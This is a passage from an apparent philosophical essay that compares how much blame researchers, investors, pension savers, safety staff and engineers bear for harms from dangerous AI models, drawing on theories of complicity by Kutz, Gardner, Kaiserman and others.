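We can also test the order on people most of us could rank without a framework. The head of model training at a large company ranks above a junior researcher on every part of the contribution, and may be a co-principal if building the model is the wrong. Suppose the junior is desperate to beat the company's rivals at any cost, while the head signed the statement asking for a slowdown. Under the rule that shared purpose only increases the blame for contributing, the junior's enthusiasm can at most double the junior's blame. If the head's refusal would have delayed a dangerous model by a week and the junior's by five hours, the head's contribution is about 34 times as large, so the head is still more to blame. Under Reagle's sum, in which purpose adds blame of its own, the junior might be more to blame than the head.

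A lead investor is also much more to blame than a pension saver whose fund holds a few shares in the company. The fund probably bought most of them from other investors, and the saver may never have chosen the fund or heard of the company. A saver who couldn't reasonably have known about the investment bears no blame.

Williams (2018), in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, gives a reason to hesitate before excusing the saver completely. Williams discusses climate change, to which people contribute by driving or heating their homes in ways that everyone around them accepts. No single person makes a noticeable difference, and nobody can live a normal life without taking part. Williams still calls them complicit, because taking part lends moral support to a way of life that does enormous harm. A saver arguably supports the way we finance AI in the same way.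 But Williams allows for degrees of culpability and thinks that guilt and blame fit such cases badly. His argument gives the saver a reason to want the system changed, and it is compatible with ranking the saver far below the lead investor.

The last pair is a safety manager who gives final approval to a reckless release and an engineer who maintains the cooling in a data centre. If the wrong is the release, the manager is a co-principal and the engineer contributed very little, so the manager, whose job was to keep people safe, is far more to blame.

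If the wrong is building the model, the engineer contributed to it by keeping the chips from overheating during training, while the manager did not contribute because they did nothing until the model existed. This is strange, because the manager's approval exposed millions more people to the model. That is a good reason to count releasing a dangerous model, as well as building one, as part of risk imposition. The release adviser would then get back the grades for reckless deployment and finish ahead of the systems designer by 5 points to 4, or by 6 to 5 on "route taken". So the only pair of groups that changed order did so because we had described the wrong too narrowly.

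### Whether to rank jobs at all

In the first of the four orders, the highest and lowest of the senior people are only 4 points apart. But the research lead is 6 points above the researcher who runs assigned experiments, and the lead investor is 7 above somebody who buys existing shares. How much a person decides makes more difference than which group they belong to. Job groups are therefore a poor basis for assigning blame, though they help us work out what to ask. We should ask a researcher whether other companies could copy the work, and a tester whether the company would have launched without the report.

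A job title is also a poor guide to whether someone can do the job properly. Williams points out that doing one's job normally supports a worthwhile arrangement in which people divide responsibilities and rely on each other, but can become complicity when others betray the arrangement's purpose. Two testers with the same job can therefore be in quite different positions if only one has managers who act on the reports.

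### Taking part without making a difference

Some philosophers would reject measuring how much difference each person makes. Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for what they intentionally do together. His principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), is that this applies "independently of the actual difference I make". If you bring the wine to a picnic and I bring the cheese, each of us can say that we had a picnic without working out who contributed more.

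Two of Kutz's examples, as Pauer-Studer describes them, resemble jobs at an AI developer. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. He may be sceptical of the company's aims, but he keeps working with it, so Kutz considers him complicit. In the second, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She protests that she only works in the lab, and Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

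On this approach, the research lead, the repair engineer and the tester belong in one group because they all knowingly take part in the company's project. A lead investor with a board seat probably joins them, while a pension saver doesn't. Kutz's principle therefore replaces our order with a line between insiders and outsiders. Lawson would move the line outwards by blaming anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, even if they don't succeed in contributing to it.

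Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves into believing that they only work in the lab. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation she serves. A basketball player can commit a foul and remain one, but can't reject the rules that make up the game. Similarly, a person whose professional role depends on a harmful practice can't coherently describe that role as harmless. This is a better answer to Miriam, but it doesn't help us rank her colleagues, because the organisation's aims are the same whichever department they work in.

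Kutz's later work is closer to Lepora and Goodin's. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that accomplices need only have been capable of making a difference. Someone who gives a burglar a second set of tools, in case the first set breaks, can be an accomplice even if the burglar never uses them. His main example is the US government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memoranda excusing the abuse of prisoners. He thinks the officials who chose the policy are easy to judge because they caused the abuse. The lawyers mostly made the policy easier to carry out, and much of the abuse would probably have happened without them, but Kutz argues that they can be accomplices too. A release adviser who writes a reassuring report after the executives have decided is in much the same position.

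Lepora and Goodin object, in *On Complicity and Compromise*, that Kutz blurs the difference between participating in a project and contributing to it from outside. There is also a dispute over whether his examples show that causes don't matter, and *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* defends a causal condition even where more people acted than the harm required. However that dispute is settled, Kutz's principle can't explain why a repair engineer has less to answer for than the research lead, though the principle does rule out the engineer's claim to have nothing to do with the company's conduct.

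### Causes without a scale, and shares of a cause

Gardner insists that complicity requires a causal contribution but, like Kutz, provides no scale for grading it. He allows that a group can be the principal and its members accomplices, so the company might commit the wrong while its researchers, engineers and safety staff all contribute to it. A researcher whose experiments all failed would only have attempted to contribute, and somebody who bought existing shares may not have done even that.

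Gardner is more useful on the excuse that somebody else would have done it. He thinks an arms dealer can't excuse his sales just by pointing out that his rivals would have made them. The dealer can appeal to his rivals' sales only if he sells weapons in order to prevent them, and even then it matters how bad his sales are compared with theirs. By this test, an employee of an AI developer who took the job to keep it from somebody more careless can offer that as a justification, but an equally replaceable colleague who took it for the salary can't. Safety staff will be able to offer this justification more often than capabilities researchers, but a capabilities researcher who joined to help a careful company stay ahead of a careless one could offer it too. Because Gardner's test sorts people by their reasons, it doesn't give a fixed order of jobs.

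Alex Kaiserman does offer a scale. He argues for partial liability in the law of accidents and injuries, where people would pay for a loss only in proportion to how much their wrongdoing contributed to causing it. *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (Kaiserman 2017), a short correction to his paper, includes a worked example. If one cause would give a 0.9 chance of the harm against a given background, and the other a 0.2 chance, we divide each figure by their total of 1.1. The first cause therefore contributed about 82 percent and the second about 18 percent.

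Suppose that a reckless release does harm, and that the research lead's method would have given a 0.4 chance of that harm and the lead investor's money a 0.2 chance. The research lead's share is two-thirds and the investor's is one-third. If we add a systems designer whose work would also have given a 0.2 chance, the research lead's share becomes a half, and the investor and designer tie at a quarter each. They tie because neither planning nor shared purpose affects the shares, although the investor was ahead of the designer in all four of our orders. With other probabilities, the designer might come first.

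Each person's share also shrinks as we add people, though nobody has behaved any better. That makes sense for dividing compensation, because the victim should be paid only once, but it is a poor way to measure blame. The research lead doesn't become less blameworthy when we also count the designer. Kaiserman's method also can't deal with risk imposition until somebody has suffered a loss. He does share our doubts about treating helpers as if they had committed the crime, and in *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021) he would abandon that form of liability altogether.

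### Ranking organisations

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish businesses that cause harm to human rights, businesses that contribute to it, and businesses whose operations, products or services are directly linked to it through a business relationship. A business that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help put it right. One that is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce it, but doesn't have to provide the remedy itself.

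A developer whose reckless release hurt people would come first in this order. A lead investor that pressed for the early launch might have contributed to the harm, while a pension fund with a small holding would at most be linked to it. Researchers, engineers and testers have no separate places, because the Principles are addressed to states and businesses. The Principles' emphasis on influence still usefully adds to Lepora and Goodin's factors, because it covers suppliers like Broadcom that have leverage but no votes.

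*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and let them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for dealing with each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. On most risks, general-purpose AI developers and the bodies that govern AI had median ratings of 4 to 5, while members of the public affected by AI had 2 to 3. The study describes the ratings for companies that supply computing or data as "comparatively low", but elsewhere describes their responsibility as moderate to high across many risks.

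This doesn't support putting researchers above infrastructure engineers, because the categories don't match. An infrastructure provider is a company such as a cloud business, while an AI developer employs researchers, infrastructure engineers and safety staff, so a high rating for developers doesn't show which of them is more to blame. Investors weren't among the seven. The experts were also rating a mixture of who ought to act, who is able to act and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A government can score highly because it could pass a law, even if it had no part in building the model.

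The study is more helpful about why people disagree. It attributes disagreement over infrastructure providers mainly to values, especially how much weight people give to near and distant causes. The weight given to proximity also determines whether the release adviser ranks above the research lead for reckless deployment, and more data about either job wouldn't settle that ranking.

### What holds across the methods

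The most defensible part of the order is that people who make the important decisions rank above people who carry them out. The framework gives this result within every group of employees, and Kutz treats the officials who chose the policy as a clearer case than the lawyers who helped. Kaiserman would agree whenever the decision contributed more to the harm than carrying it out did, as it usually will. Ranking the pension saver at or near the bottom is equally defensible, because the saver decides nothing and contributes almost nothing.

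The ranking of research leads against systems designers is less secure. It depends heavily on planning and shared purpose, which Kaiserman ignores, and on treating their contributions as about equal in size. Research leads rank above lead investors on the "route taken" reading whatever the weights, but on the other reading the order depends on the weights, unless the investor is backing an established company. The position of safety staff is the least secure, because it depends on how we describe the wrong and how much we care about proximity, and it doesn't account for any harm they prevented. Gardner would also want to know why they took the job.

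Replaceability matters most for ordinary researchers, whose centrality is low only on the "would it have happened anyway" reading. Kutz, Gardner and Kaiserman disagree about almost everything else, but none of them would reduce a person's responsibility just because someone else would have replaced them. Kutz points out that a burglar might have managed a similar burglary without your tools, but not the one he committed with them, which is effectively the "route taken" reading. Someone deciding whether to accept a research job can still reasonably ask what refusing would achieve. But if they take the job and their work ends up in a dangerous model, the fact that others would have taken it is a poor reason to blame them less.
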